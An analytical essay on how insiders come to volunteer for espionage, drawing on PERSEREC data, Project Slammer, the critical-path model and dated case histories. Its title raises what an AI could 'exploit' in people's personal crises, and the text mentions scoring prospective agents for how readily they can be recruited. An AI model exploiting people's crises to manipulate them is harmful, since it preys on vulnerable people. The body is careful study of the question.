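# Personal Crises and Critical-Path Models: How Insiders Come to Volunteer, and What an AI Could Notice or Exploit

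## Insiders who volunteer and how they are studied

In March 2025 Nathan Laatsch, a civilian employee in the US Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, wrote to an email account he believed belonged to a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. An FBI agent answered. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty to trying to give classified info*, Laatsch then copied secrets from his workstation onto notepaper, at times hid the notes in his socks and lunchbox, and left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia. He wanted citizenship of the country and said he did not need "material compensation", as Gokmen (2026) reported in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*. He pleaded guilty in August 2026.

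Laatsch was an insider, meaning someone who can use authorized access to an organization to harm it. He was also a volunteer, because he made the first approach to the outside party. Intelligence officers call such a person a walk-in, even one who only writes. A recruited source is an insider whom someone else draws in. The recruiter need not be an intelligence officer. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who spied for the Soviet Union, recruited his own son. The distinction depends only on who makes the first approach, so a volunteer may take instructions afterward, as Laatsch did when the FBI agent steered him toward particular subjects.

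Many insiders who spy do not hold a security clearance, which is a government's official approval for access to classified information. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a report for the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), found that 44% of the offenders who began in 1990 or later held no current clearance. Randy Jeffries had none in 1985, when he was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed documents for federal agencies and congressional committees. He took home classified pages that he was supposed to destroy, then telephoned the Soviet Military Office to say he was coming over.

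Espionage in its classic form means passing controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. Leaking means giving such information to the press or the public. For example, Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst who had served in the US Air Force, pleaded guilty to illegally obtaining classified information and disclosing it to a reporter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Disclosing Classified Information*. The distinction has blurred in practice because US authorities increasingly treat leaks as espionage. Herbig's total includes leakers, unregistered agents of foreign governments, and people who broke export-control or trade-secret law, so her percentages cover somewhat more than people who offered secrets to a foreign state. Classic espionage makes up 78% of her cases from 1990 onward, compared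 with about 95% before.

That total is 209 Americans since 1947. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered and the other 40% were recruited. Fischer found a similar split in *Espionage by the Numbers*, an earlier study for the Defense Security Service. It covered 148 cases up to 1998 and counted 87 volunteers (62%), 24 people recruited by family or friends, and 29 recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Most of those relatives and friends had themselves volunteered, so much of the recruited group also traces back to a volunteer.

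The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both appear to rest on the database that PERSEREC began, and many of the same people must be in both. Volunteers may also be overrepresented among known cases because they fail more often. Fischer reports that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, compared with 7% of recruits.

### Where the evidence comes from

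PERSEREC was created in response to the Walker case. In 1985 the FBI arrested eleven American spies, including Walker, who had been spying for about twenty years. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then asked the Pentagon to base its personnel security rules on research. Much of what security officials believed about spies was folklore. At various times they had expected spies to be communists, deep-cover foreigners or homosexuals, as Fischer recalls in *Espionage: Why Does it Happen?*, an essay from the 1990s. PERSEREC opened in 1986 and began collecting every American espionage case since the Second World War that it could document from open sources. Wood and Wiskoff (1992) published the first results, on 117 people, in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*.

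The method has changed little since. Researchers gather newspaper and magazine accounts, biographies and published case histories, and coders use a detailed codebook to turn them into variables such as age, job, clearance, who made the first approach, motive and sentence. The database includes some serious cases that a list of convictions would miss, because it also covers people who defected, died or killed themselves before trial, or accepted a lesser charge in a plea bargain, provided there is clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage.

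A collection like this can be used to compare groups, such as volunteers with recruits or one period with another, though Herbig points out that 209 people are too few for anything beyond simple frequencies. It records private life much less well. Marital status at the start of the espionage is unknown for 9 of her 67 recent cases, and education for 27. She warns that a "no" in the coding of how spies transmitted their material means only that no open source mentions the method. The data would presumably also miss a separation or a family illness that no reporter heard about.

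Motive is the hardest thing to code. Herbig's coders ranked each person's motives as primary, secondary or tertiary where the evidence allowed. She calls this a subjective judgment because it relied on written sources, not interviews. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime to explanations offenders give after arrest, because captured spies tend to view their past intentions generously, but for some of them the later explanation is the only evidence available.

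Project Slammer instead interviewed the spies themselves. The US intelligence agencies set it up in the 1980s on a proposal by Neil Hibler, an Air Force psychologist who became its director. In the proposal, *Understanding Espionage*, Hibler borrowed the method from the FBI's Behavioral Science Unit, whose members had learned about serial murderers by interviewing them in prison. Each subject had to be a convicted spy who had exhausted all appeals, and was to receive immunity from further prosecution for the offense so that he had less to lose by talking. The team would record a full life history on videotape and give psychological tests, then compare the results, where possible, with those of tests the subject had taken when he was hired. Hibler planned to begin with one pilot case and four more before expanding the study, at an estimated cost of $35,000 for the first year.

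Convicted spies may lie, as Hibler himself pointed out. His remedy was to interview the people who had been closest to the subject at the time, including spouses, lovers and colleagues, with offers of immunity and anonymity. Their accounts help to check facts such as drinking or sudden money, but are less useful for checking what the man was thinking, which he may have told no one. Prisoners also probably embellish their stories as they retell them. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988) reported to the program's sponsors that journalists and independent researchers wanted to interview the same prisoners, and that the team worried too many interviews could spoil the project's own.

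By the time of Fischer's essay, thirty prisoners had taken part. Much of what the project produced was technical or classified. Its best-known document, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), is a few pages long and circulates as a transcription by the website AntiPolygraph.org. All the subjects up to then were men, and most were volunteers. The report mainly describes how they saw themselves when they began spying. It also says that they almost always thought of espionage only after they had reached a position of trust, a finding that bears on volunteers in particular. Fischer says the same of the thirty, none of whom had taken a sensitive job in order to spy. If that is right, even a thorough background check at hiring would have found no plan to spy, and whatever turned these people toward espionage either happened later or lay dormant until something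 later set it off.

Drug and alcohol abuse shows why both kinds of source are useful. Wood and Wiskoff's database recorded known abuse in 39 of 117 people, so it may be a warning sign, but a coded "yes" does not show whether the abuse led to espionage or resulted from it. The same problem arises with debts and broken marriages. The Slammer researchers could ask when the abuse took place, and they reported that it was not typical of the period in which their subjects held a position of trust. It might have come before or after.

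Court records are more exact and much narrower. Prosecutors have to establish what the defendant took, when, and to whom he tried to give it, so indictments and plea documents are detailed about dates and the material taken. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* reports that Jareh Dalke worked at the National Security Agency from June 6 to July 1, 2022, and that he admitted to six counts of attempting to transmit defense information to an agent of Russia. With such facts, a researcher can check whether a dismissal or a bankruptcy came before the first contact. Court records cover the defendant's state of mind only as far as the charge requires. Even the charge can mislead, because prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser offense to keep classified material out of open court.

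Official reviews examine the employer as well as the spy. After the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Moscow, in February 1994, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1994) opened an eight-month inquiry. The committee built on the findings of the CIA's inspector general, held over a hundred hours of interviews, read more than twelve linear feet of files, and talked to Ames himself. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the case of Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, in the *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Investigators with this kind of access can establish what supervisors knew and did, which newspapers seldom can. But governments order such reviews for the worst cases, so a junior volunteer whom the FBI stops at his first letter is unlikely to get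 one.

All four kinds of source describe people who were caught, so they omit volunteers who were never detected and employees who went through the same troubles but never volunteered.

### Vulnerability and stress

Most explanations of why an insider volunteers rely on the diathesis-stress model from clinical psychology. A diathesis is an inherited or acquired predisposition to a disorder. According to the model, the disorder appears when enough stress acts on the predisposition, and the stronger the predisposition, the less stress it takes. Similarly, a mug with a hairline crack can hold cold water for years and then split when someone fills it with boiling water, which would not harm a sound mug.

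Psychologists have combined vulnerability and stress in different ways. In an additive version, the two sum toward a threshold, and enough stress will push anyone past it. In an interactive version they multiply, so a person with no vulnerability can withstand any amount of stress. If the additive version holds for insiders, everyone under severe pressure deserves some attention from their employer. If the interactive version holds, pressure matters only for people who are already vulnerable, and the employer would first have to identify them.

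Fischer reports that the Slammer researchers found a similar pattern in case after case, in which a psychologically vulnerable person took a sensitive job, later felt emotional pain, frustration or anger that he could not handle, and turned to espionage as a way out. Severe childhood abuse contributed to some of the cases, and mounting debts or a craving for professional recognition set off others.

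Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the Army, gave interviewers an account that closely fits the pattern. He had been under psychiatric treatment for about three years, with several stays in a hospital ward. About two years after that, his mother died suddenly, and a year later his wife was diagnosed with cancer. Most of his espionage took place during the three years of her illness. But Dolce could not say whether his mother died shortly before he started spying or shortly after. A stress that came after the spying began cannot have triggered it, so even a frank and detailed account may not show whether a crisis led to the act.

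Some evidence also counts against too strong a reading of the idea. Hibler cites the psychologists who screened CIA applicants and noticed that a number of spies were psychologically unremarkable compared with their colleagues. In those cases the main cause seemed to be the situation, which gave the person a sense that he was entitled to break the rules. Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who already knows that a man spied will nearly always find a weakness in his past. If a researcher infers a vulnerability only from the fact that he spied, it doesn't explain why he did.

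Unlike an illness, espionage is also a decision, and it requires more than distress. Herbig lists five necessary elements: opportunity, conception, motive, a lack of internal constraints, and ineffective external constraints. Diathesis and stress may explain the motive and the collapse of a person's inner restraints, but they explain little about opportunity or the people around him who might have stepped in. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers's critical-path model, the most widely used account of insider acts, keeps the predisposition and the stressor and adds the behavior that colleagues can see and the employer's response to it.

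## How the critical-path model works

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist and former intelligence officer, developed the model from cases of computer sabotage. In the late 1990s he studied programmers, system administrators and network engineers who had damaged their employers' systems or held them to ransom. One, an engineer at an energy plant, had a terminally ill wife and was on probation after a series of angry episodes at work. He resented a new supervisor who had no technical training. After managers sent him home, colleagues discovered he had altered the plant's controls and safety systems, and he refused to give up the password.

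Shaw saw much the same sequence in Project Slammer's interviews with spies. As he summarized them in 1998, a person with certain traits came under acute stress, reacted emotionally and then made poor judgments, while colleagues and supervisors failed to step in. The later model replaced the emotional reaction and the poor judgment with behavior that other people can see, such as an outburst. This makes the model easier for security officers to use, but it explains less about how distress leads to a decision to betray an employer.

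In 2005 Shaw and Fischer published in-depth studies of ten technology insiders. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) said the studies emphasized how people in the workplace experienced each insider as he moved from disgruntlement to attack. In 2006 both joined a team that examined how much sabotage and espionage had in common. In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) diagrammed the causes of each, checked the diagrams against real cases and looked for what the diagrams shared.

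Band and colleagues made six observations about spies and saboteurs. Most had personal predispositions in common, stressful events usually contributed to the act, other people could often see worrying behavior, and employers often ignored or missed broken rules. These four observations correspond to the elements of the critical-path model. The other two were that insiders' actions on computers could have given warning, and that weak physical and electronic access controls made both crimes easier. The model includes the computer actions as a type of behavior but leaves out access controls. It therefore covers opportunity poorly, although Herbig considers opportunity necessary for espionage.

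Shaw and Sellers set out the standard version of the model in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Shaw and the psychologist Mark Lenzenweger reviewed and refined the model in 2022, and Shaw (2024) described further changes, many of which came from security staff trained in it.

The name comes from business and medicine, where, according to Shaw and Sellers, people use the method to find how processes interrelate and where they are most vulnerable. In project management, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. A builder cannot put up walls before the foundation has set, or a roof before the walls, so a week lost on any of them delays the whole house, while a week lost on the garden may not. In medicine, a critical pathway is a timed plan of care for patients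 with the same condition, which lets staff notice when a patient falls behind. The insider version also looks for points where someone could intervene, but its steps don't strictly have to happen in order, and nobody can say how long each should take.

### The four elements

The table lists the sub-types in Shaw and Sellers's diagram and the changes that Shaw had made by 2024.

| Element | Sub-types in 2015 | Changes by 2024 |
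|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions | Medical or psychiatric conditions; personality or social-skills issues; previous rule violations; social-network risks | Adds immaturity |
| Stressors | Personal; professional; financial | Adds organizational, community and social-identity stressors |
| Concerning behaviors | Interpersonal; technical; security; financial; personnel; mental health or addictions; social network; travel | Adds radicalization; omits mental health or addictions from the diagram |
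| Problematic organizational responses | Failing to notice; having no set way of judging risk; investigating poorly; firing the person abruptly or otherwise making matters worse | Renames the element "maladaptive organisation response" |

Predispositions are the characteristics a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers write, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since the psychologists who screened CIA applicants thought some spies unremarkable. Shaw and Sellers are more cautious in saying that only a small minority of people with these characteristics go on to harm their employer, and only after further stress.

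A psychiatric disorder or a drinking problem can impair judgment and self-control, while a personality disorder biases how someone takes in information about himself and other people. Shaw and Sellers's example is Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel. He had been bullied throughout his childhood, used drugs and lied compulsively to impress people. Fischer reports that the Slammer researchers kept meeting two nearly opposite personalities, one manipulative and dominant, the other passive and easily influenced. Most of their subjects were the manipulative type. If opposite personalities can both lead to espionage, a list of risky traits will fit many people.

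A record of broken rules, by contrast, is evidence of how a person treats rules, rather than something that affects him by itself. After John Walker was arrested for burgling a gas station in 1955, a judge gave him a choice between the military and jail, and he enlisted. Shaw and Sellers also cite an early study of insiders who attacked computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 30% had significant prior violations. The other 70% presumably did not, so a clean record is weak reassurance.

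Social-network risks are relationships with people who have criminal or competing interests, who can supply a motive, an example or a customer. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, came from a family with two generations of police corruption, which he said had "really lowered the bar" for him. Shaw and Sellers add travel history as another predisposition in their text, though not in their diagram. Their example is Ana Montes, who spent summers in Puerto Rico and a year of college in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Many American students spend a year in Madrid, so her travel would mean very little without the recruitment.

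The best-known figures on predispositions concern alcohol. Shaw and Sellers report that 20 of 24 convicted American spies "had difficulties with alcohol". Eleven were heavy drinkers, nine drank more while they were spying, seven had convictions for drunk driving, and 16 reported a family history of alcoholism. The figures come from declassified extracts of a 1993 study of Americans arrested for espionage, whom researchers interviewed and tested in prison. Shaw and Sellers date the study to 2010, which is the year of the handbook for security-clearance officials where they found the numbers. The study was probably Project Slammer, which used the same methods.

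The wording also changed along the way. In the handbook, 20 of the 24 "had been drinkers", a much weaker claim. Heuer (1991), in *Alcohol Use and Abuse*, a background report for US security personnel, cites a national survey in which 66% of Americans aged 12 and over had drunk alcohol in the previous year. At that rate, about 16 of any 24 people would be drinkers, and somewhat more if most were men, so 20 is not remarkable.

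The eleven heavy drinkers are better evidence. Heuer puts heavy drinkers at about 6.5% of the population, which would be one or two people in 24. The interviewers may have meant something different by "heavy", but eleven is far more than one or two. The seven drunk-driving convictions also suggest a high rate of problem drinking, since Heuer cites two studies in which 90% of people arrested for drunk driving had a drinking problem serious enough to need treatment.

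Even so, the study covers only 24 people, all of them caught and willing to talk, and it has no comparison group of colleagues with similar jobs who never spied. The nine who drank more once they started spying may have done so because of the espionage. Drinkers may also be easier to catch. Fischer reports that among the 117 offenders in PERSEREC's database, those the authorities stopped before any information was lost were more likely to abuse drugs or alcohol. The family history best fits the definition of a predisposition, because a parent's drinking during the subject's childhood came before any espionage.

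The next step is a stressor, which Shaw and Sellers define as an event, good or bad, that changes someone's responsibilities and takes effort to adjust to. Even a promotion could count. Everyone has stressors, but Shaw and Sellers argue that they most strongly affect people who already have predispositions, leading to disgruntlement and then misbehavior. They compare the idea to General Strain Theory from criminology, which explains juvenile crime partly by the anger and frustration that follow painful events. In one count they cite, most insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government.

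Their example of personal stress is Thomas Dolce. They count his mother's death among the stressors behind his espionage but do not mention that she may have died after he began spying.

Shaw has since widened the category to include organizational stressors, such as mergers, redundancies and changes of leadership, and community stressors, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. It also now includes social-identity stress, which arises when an employer's norms clash with those of an employee's group, as when employees resented pandemic health rules at work. These additions may help an employer understand why its whole workforce is more troubled in one year than in another, but they are less useful for singling out one person, because an event that affects everyone cannot explain why only one employee acted.

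Concerning behaviors are violations of rules, law, policy or accepted practice that managers or coworkers have observed. They include failures to act, such as not reporting something. Pollard threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic stories of kidnapping and torture. Some behaviors are clues to the form an attack will take. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a vast number of classified records, had earlier posted a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure facility. Such behavior may not change the person's thinking, but it gives the employer a chance to respond.

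Shaw and Sellers treat a predisposition that shows itself during employment as a concerning behavior. Aldrich Ames had alcohol-related violations both before and after he joined the CIA, so his drinking counts as both a predisposition and a concerning behavior. An analyst who adds up risk factors could therefore count one long-standing problem twice.

This element depends on people showing some sign of trouble, and some show none. Shaw and Sellers cite Montes here too, because she walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienated colleagues in her field. But by 2022 Shaw was using her as an example of an insider who avoids notice. Her behavior seems to have looked significant mainly to people who already knew what she had done.

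The organization's response is the last element. Managers may do nothing because privacy rules, or offices that do not share information, keep them from learning about the behavior. Coworkers may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, do not want to ruin a career, or believe that management favors the person. Inaction leaves a troubled employee in place with all his access. Managers can also do too much, and their response then becomes a new stressor. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications, and several years later he hacked its systems. He blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

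The path ends with the hostile act, which seldom happens without preparation. Shaw's 2024 diagram labels this stage "crime scripts" and divides it into planning, recruitment, operational security and action. A volunteer who looks up how to reach an embassy, or tests whether he can copy a file unnoticed, would have reached this stage.

### What Shaw and Sellers claim about the path

According to the model, the risk that someone will harm the organization rises as more factors act on him over time. The factors appear to accumulate in roughly the order shown in the diagram. Very few employees in any organization show all of them, and even those who do can leave the path because of mitigating factors or a successful intervention by the employer.

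The claim about the order of events has the least evidence. To support it, Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose title describes the analysis as preliminary. Later in the same article, they list this order among the hypotheses researchers could test.

Even if few employees show every factor, it does not follow that most spies do, or that most employees who show every factor will become spies. The model's developers have only begun to test how well it identifies future offenders.

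People can leave the path, so nobody on it is certain to become a traitor. This makes the model more humane but also harder to refute. If a man with debts, a divorce, a reprimand and a neglectful boss never betrays anyone, a defender of the model can always say that something in his life must have held him back. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to record what support each person had before learning whether that person betrayed anyone.

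The 2022 refinements loosened the sequence. Stressors and bad organizational responses can now come at any point, even before the first day of work, as when an employer hires an applicant despite known problems. People can also reach the same act by different routes, so someone missing one element may still be a risk. Both changes fit the cases better than a fixed order does, but the order now predicts little. The model still holds that risk changes and that an employer should assess a person more than once. It did not yet treat volunteers and recruits separately, although Lenzenweger and Shaw wanted to add that distinction, which could matter a good deal. Shaw illustrates immaturity, a newly added predisposition, with Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, and Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee in Ghana. Both became involved through a lover and did not volunteer.

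### Benedict Arnold on the path

Shaw and Sellers illustrate the model with three cases. The oldest is that of Benedict Arnold, the American general who, like Laatsch, volunteered. In 1780 he plotted to hand the fort at West Point to the British.

The predispositions listed are that he was a daredevil and show-off who often got into fights, had been arrested for assault and disorderly conduct, and had a history of smuggling. They also include his many personal and professional relationships with British officials, which count as a social-network risk.

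His stressors began early, with deaths in the family and an alcoholic father. War wounds crippled him, and he faced career setbacks, lawsuits and serious money trouble. These stressors include all three of the 2015 sub-types.

The list of concerning behaviors is the longest. His superiors relieved him for insubordination. He sent Congress a petulant letter about how badly it had treated him, insulted the members of a court-martial, and wrote a disgruntled letter to George Washington. He faced charges of abusing his power and was convicted of misdemeanors, for which Washington reprimanded him. He turned down a command Washington offered him and asked the French for a loan.

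As for the organization's response, Washington apparently did not know how disaffected Arnold was, and he was not worried that Arnold had been asking about American spies working against the British. Arnold hid his letters to the British and his meetings with them.

The dates fit the path less neatly than they appear to in the table. Arnold first offered his services to the British in May 1779, and Washington did not reprimand him until April 1780, so the reprimand may have hardened his resolve but cannot have prompted that offer. When he refused the field command that summer, he was already trying to get West Point, so the refusal was part of the plot and not a warning of it. The reprimand is also listed among Arnold's own behaviors, though it was something the army did to him. Shaw and Sellers do not compare him with other Continental Army officers, many of whom also had wounds, debts and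 grievances against Congress but stayed loyal.

### Turning the path into a score

Band and colleagues had recommended in 2006 that researchers build an instrument for measuring insider risk, and Shaw and Sellers took up the idea. An analyst would give points to the risk issues found under each element, add them up, and compare the total with those of known cases. The scores could help investigators decide which cases to pursue first. Because the factors change, an employer could also score people in especially sensitive jobs repeatedly and watch for a rise. Shaw and Sellers proposed no particular point values. They meant the framework mainly for employees who had already come to the attention of security staff, and they recommended more specific scales for judging risks such as violence or theft of intellectual property.

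Adding ratings for vulnerability and stress means treating stress as equally risky for everyone, however vulnerable they are. Suppose an analyst rates predispositions and stressors from 0 to 10. An employee with no known predisposition who is having a terrible year gets 0 and 8, and one with moderate problems of both kinds gets 4 and 4. Both total 8 if the ratings are added, but multiplying them gives 0 for the first employee and 16 for the second. Shaw and Sellers describe stress as affecting vulnerable people most, which fits multiplication better, but they propose a sum. By 2022 Lenzenweger and Shaw acknowledged that adding was an assumption. They gave recent stressors more weight than old ones and otherwise mostly counted each factor equally.

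Shaw has since turned the proposal into software called Pathfinder, which takes an analyst through questions drawn from each element. It produces an overall score and one for each category, and compares them with scores from "known bad" cases. A new case takes about two hours. After colleagues complained about the time, Lenzenweger and Shaw produced the CPIR-Index, which takes about 20 minutes.

Shaw reports that analysts who score the same case with Pathfinder reach similar results, and that the two tools correlate closely. That is evidence of consistency, but two versions of one model could agree just as closely if the model were wrong. Shaw also founded and runs Insider Risk Group, a company that trains people to use the model, so tests by outsiders would carry more weight than his own.

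Shaw and Sellers also suggested that intelligence officers could use the score to judge whether a prospective agent was open to recruitment and whether he was too risky to take on.

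## Divorce, bereavement and career failure before espionage

Herbig's coders looked for personal problems in the six months before each of her 209 Americans began spying. They also looked for a trigger, meaning an event that seems to have pushed the person into acting. Her example is someone in the middle of a divorce who is barely coping until another lawyer's bill arrives, and who then carries out a plan he had been resisting. The table leaves out her entries on debt, greed and spending, although trouble with debt was the most common entry of all, at 68 people.

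| What the coders recorded | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| **Within six months before** | | |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| Engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Living apart from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
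| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |
| **Trigger** | | |
| Conflict, at work or in private | 16 | 8% |
| Immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |

The same person can appear in several rows. One failing marriage could produce entries for marital problems, an affair, living apart, divorce and a new partner, so adding up the rows would exaggerate how many people had trouble at home. There is no row for career failure. The closest row, conflict as a trigger, combines quarrels at work with private ones, so these figures don't show how many spies had lost a job or missed a promotion.

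Herbig warns that much of this information is missing, but she does not say for how many people the coders found nothing. There are 39 trigger entries, so at least 170 of the 209 people, or 81%, have no trigger on record. Some of them may have had none, and others may have had one that no reporter or prosecutor wrote about.

Herbig divides by all 209 people, so a blank counts as a "no". If the coders were right about the 19 separations and divorces, the true figure is at least 9%. If the sources described home life properly for only 100 people, the rate among them would be 19%, but that is probably too high for the whole group, since a journalist is more likely to mention a divorce than an uneventful marriage. The blanks also affect some rows more than others. A divorce leaves court papers, while a friend's death may leave nothing that anyone connects with the case, so the 3% for bereavement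 could be much too low.

### Trouble at work

The best-known figures on problems at work come from Rhiannon Weaver's unpublished 2010 manuscript, which is also the basis for the claim that events on the path follow a rough order. Other researchers know its results through Shaw and Sellers, who report that 78% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before communicating with a foreign government, and 92% had one before providing it with controlled or classified information. These events included poor performance reviews, a stressful work environment and problems with other people. Shaw and Sellers do not give the number of insiders, the period covered or any comparison group.

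Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether 78% is high or ordinary. If an average employee had a one-in-four chance each year of at least one such event, 76% of all employees would have had one after five years and 92% after nine. This rate is hypothetical, but an employee who has never worked in a stressful environment or fallen out with a colleague must be fairly unusual.

The rise from 78% to 92% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Insiders normally make contact before they hand anything over, so anyone who had a bad experience before the first contact also had one before the handover. If both percentages describe the same people, about 14% had their first recorded trouble at work only after contacting the foreign government. That trouble cannot have prompted the contact and might have resulted from it, since someone conducting a secret correspondence may well do their job badly.

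Some evidence suggests that grievances matter more to volunteers than to recruits. In the PERSEREC figures that Fischer reproduces, disgruntlement or revenge accounts for 17 of the 94 motives coded for volunteers (18%), 3 of 31 for people recruited by a foreign service (10%), and 1 of 24 for those recruited by family or friends (4%). The numbers are small, and a person can be disgruntled without suffering any setback, but the difference makes sense because a volunteer needs his own reasons to make the approach.

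### Cause, occasion and excuse

A crisis that comes before espionage can be a cause, an occasion or an excuse. It is a cause if the person would never have spied without it, and an occasion if he was ready to spy anyway and the crisis only determined when he did. It is an excuse if it made no difference and he or his lawyer brought it up afterward. One crisis can have two of these roles, because a spy may later describe a real occasion as the cause.

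The dates matter in the case of Thomas Dolce, the Army civilian whose mother died suddenly and whose wife then developed cancer. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspect Pleads Guilty to Spying for South Africa* reports that he looked for work in South Africa in 1971 but was disappointed by the prospects and by a rule that he must live there for a year before doing defense work. In 1973 he took a job at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. He wrote an unclassified paper on clandestine warfare and sent it to the State Department and the CIA, but neither responded. He then sent it to the South African embassy, and in 1978 a military attaché there met him and said that his country would be most appreciative of any information he could provide. In the fall of 1979 Dolce gave the attaché part of a ballistics report classified as secret, and he continued supplying information until 1983.

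By his own account, his mother died around the time that "all of this started" and his wife fell ill about a year later. If he meant his first secret report, his mother died in about 1979 and his wife in about 1983. If he meant his first contact with the embassy, both deaths came about a year earlier. In either case, his wife fell ill after he had made contact, and his interest in South Africa began at least seven years before either event. Her illness therefore cannot explain why he approached the embassy, though it may help explain why he went on for so long. His mother's death could have prompted the approach.

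Shaw and Sellers make the connection look closer than it was. In their shortened quotation, Dolce says he was "a real mess for about three years" and then, after an ellipsis, that his mother died. In the full version that Fischer prints, the three years refer to his earlier psychiatric treatment. Dolce also said he had come to appreciate the effect of his mother's death more in the past year, long after he had stopped spying. He may have been right, but the reason he gave investigators was political. South African troops faced Soviet equipment in Angola, and he thought the United States should be helping them. He once refused an offer to cover his expenses, and the government found no sign that South Africa had paid him. It also said he had considered spying again in 1988, about five years after his wife's death.

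Harold Nicholson's divorce is easier to date. He and his wife separated in June 1992, as he was finishing two years as head of the CIA's Bucharest station, and she filed for divorce. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Was in Divorce Battle, Documents Show* (1996) reported, citing court papers, that the couple had moved at least 19 times since they married in 1973. Nicholson took the three children to his next post, in Kuala Lumpur, and fought for custody from there.

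The next dates come from the FBI affidavit published by the Department of Justice (1996). During his last months in Kuala Lumpur, Nicholson met a Russian intelligence officer four times, with the CIA's permission. The last meeting was on June 29, 1994, and his savings account received a $12,000 wire transfer the next day. On August 31, the divorce court's final order gave him custody of the children and required him to pay his former wife $650 a month. The Spokesman-Review's *Cia Says Agent's Bills Led To Sale Of Secrets* listed alimony and the property settlement among the costs straining his salary when he began to spy. The court had not yet ordered either at that point, though he could presumably expect both.

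His career was going well. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspected CIA Turncoat Was a Spy on the Way Up* (1996) described the move to Kuala Lumpur as a promotion, because the station there was larger than the one in Bucharest. The CIA turned him down for several foreign posts, including one as station chief, but only in 1996, about two years after the first payment. A coder who didn't check the dates could mistake those refusals for a stressor that preceded his espionage.

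At his sentencing in 1997, Nicholson said he had spied to make up to his children for his long absences and for "failing to keep my marriage together". The prosecutor, Helen Fahey, answered that "an awful lot of people get divorced and don't spy for the Russians", as the Los Angeles Times' *Convicted CIA Turncoat Gets 23 1/2 Years in Prison* reported. She was right that divorce alone is not enough to make someone spy, but that does not rule it out as a contributing cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

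His spending is a better test of his explanation, and it only partly supports his story about the children. Of the roughly $120,000 in unexplained money that the FBI had traced by his arrest, he put about $5,000 into accounts he held jointly with his children and spent about $12,000 on a car for his son. He also stayed at a Singapore hotel where rooms cost more than $300 a night and visited a Hawaiian resort with his Thai girlfriend. Most of the rest went into his own accounts or paid off his credit cards, though some of it must have supported the household where the children lived.

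Nicholson offended again from prison by having his youngest son, Nathaniel, collect more money from the Russians, and he told him to share it with his grandparents and siblings, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The authorities arrested Nathaniel in 2008, fourteen years after the divorce. By then Nicholson clearly did not need a crisis to offend, but the divorce might still have led him to overcome his scruples the first time.

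Some volunteers have no known personal crisis. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee arrested in 2025, was allegedly disgruntled with the Trump administration. A political grievance might count as a stressor under Shaw's broader definition, but it is not a personal crisis. Prosecutors did not need to look for one, because proving the offense does not require it.

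### What evidence would tell them apart

In a single case, the most useful evidence is the date of the first step toward espionage, which is usually earlier than the first handover. A crisis that came after that step can explain only why the person continued. If he showed interest before the crisis, as Dolce did with his job search in 1971, the crisis is more likely to have been an occasion for spying than its cause. Messages or diary entries from the time are the best guard against excuses made later. If he stopped when the crisis passed, for example when his divorce was settled, that is also some evidence that the crisis was driving him, although he may have stopped because he lost his access or his nerve.

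None of this can show what the person would have done without the crisis. To find out, researchers would need to compare spies with colleagues of the same age, rank and access, and count how many in each group had a divorce or a death in the family over the same six months. A senior official made a similar point after Nicholson's arrest by asking a reporter how many divorced 46-year-old men worked at the CIA. If many do, divorce would do little to identify a spy.

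Where there are no suitable colleagues for comparison, researchers could compare each spy with himself. Epidemiologists studying heart attacks do this by comparing what a patient did in the hours before the attack with what he did in the same hours on an ordinary day. If divorces and bereavements are more common in the months before the first contact than in the spy's earlier years, they probably have something to do with the spying. That would suggest they are more than excuses, but it would not show whether they caused the spying or only affected when it began.

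Testing whether crises cause espionage or only affect its timing would require following employees for many years. If crises only affect timing, employees who go through one should spy earlier than others but be no more likely to spy eventually. If crises are causes, these employees should also be more likely to spy at all. Espionage is so rare that such a study would need an enormous number of people, and nobody is likely to carry it out.

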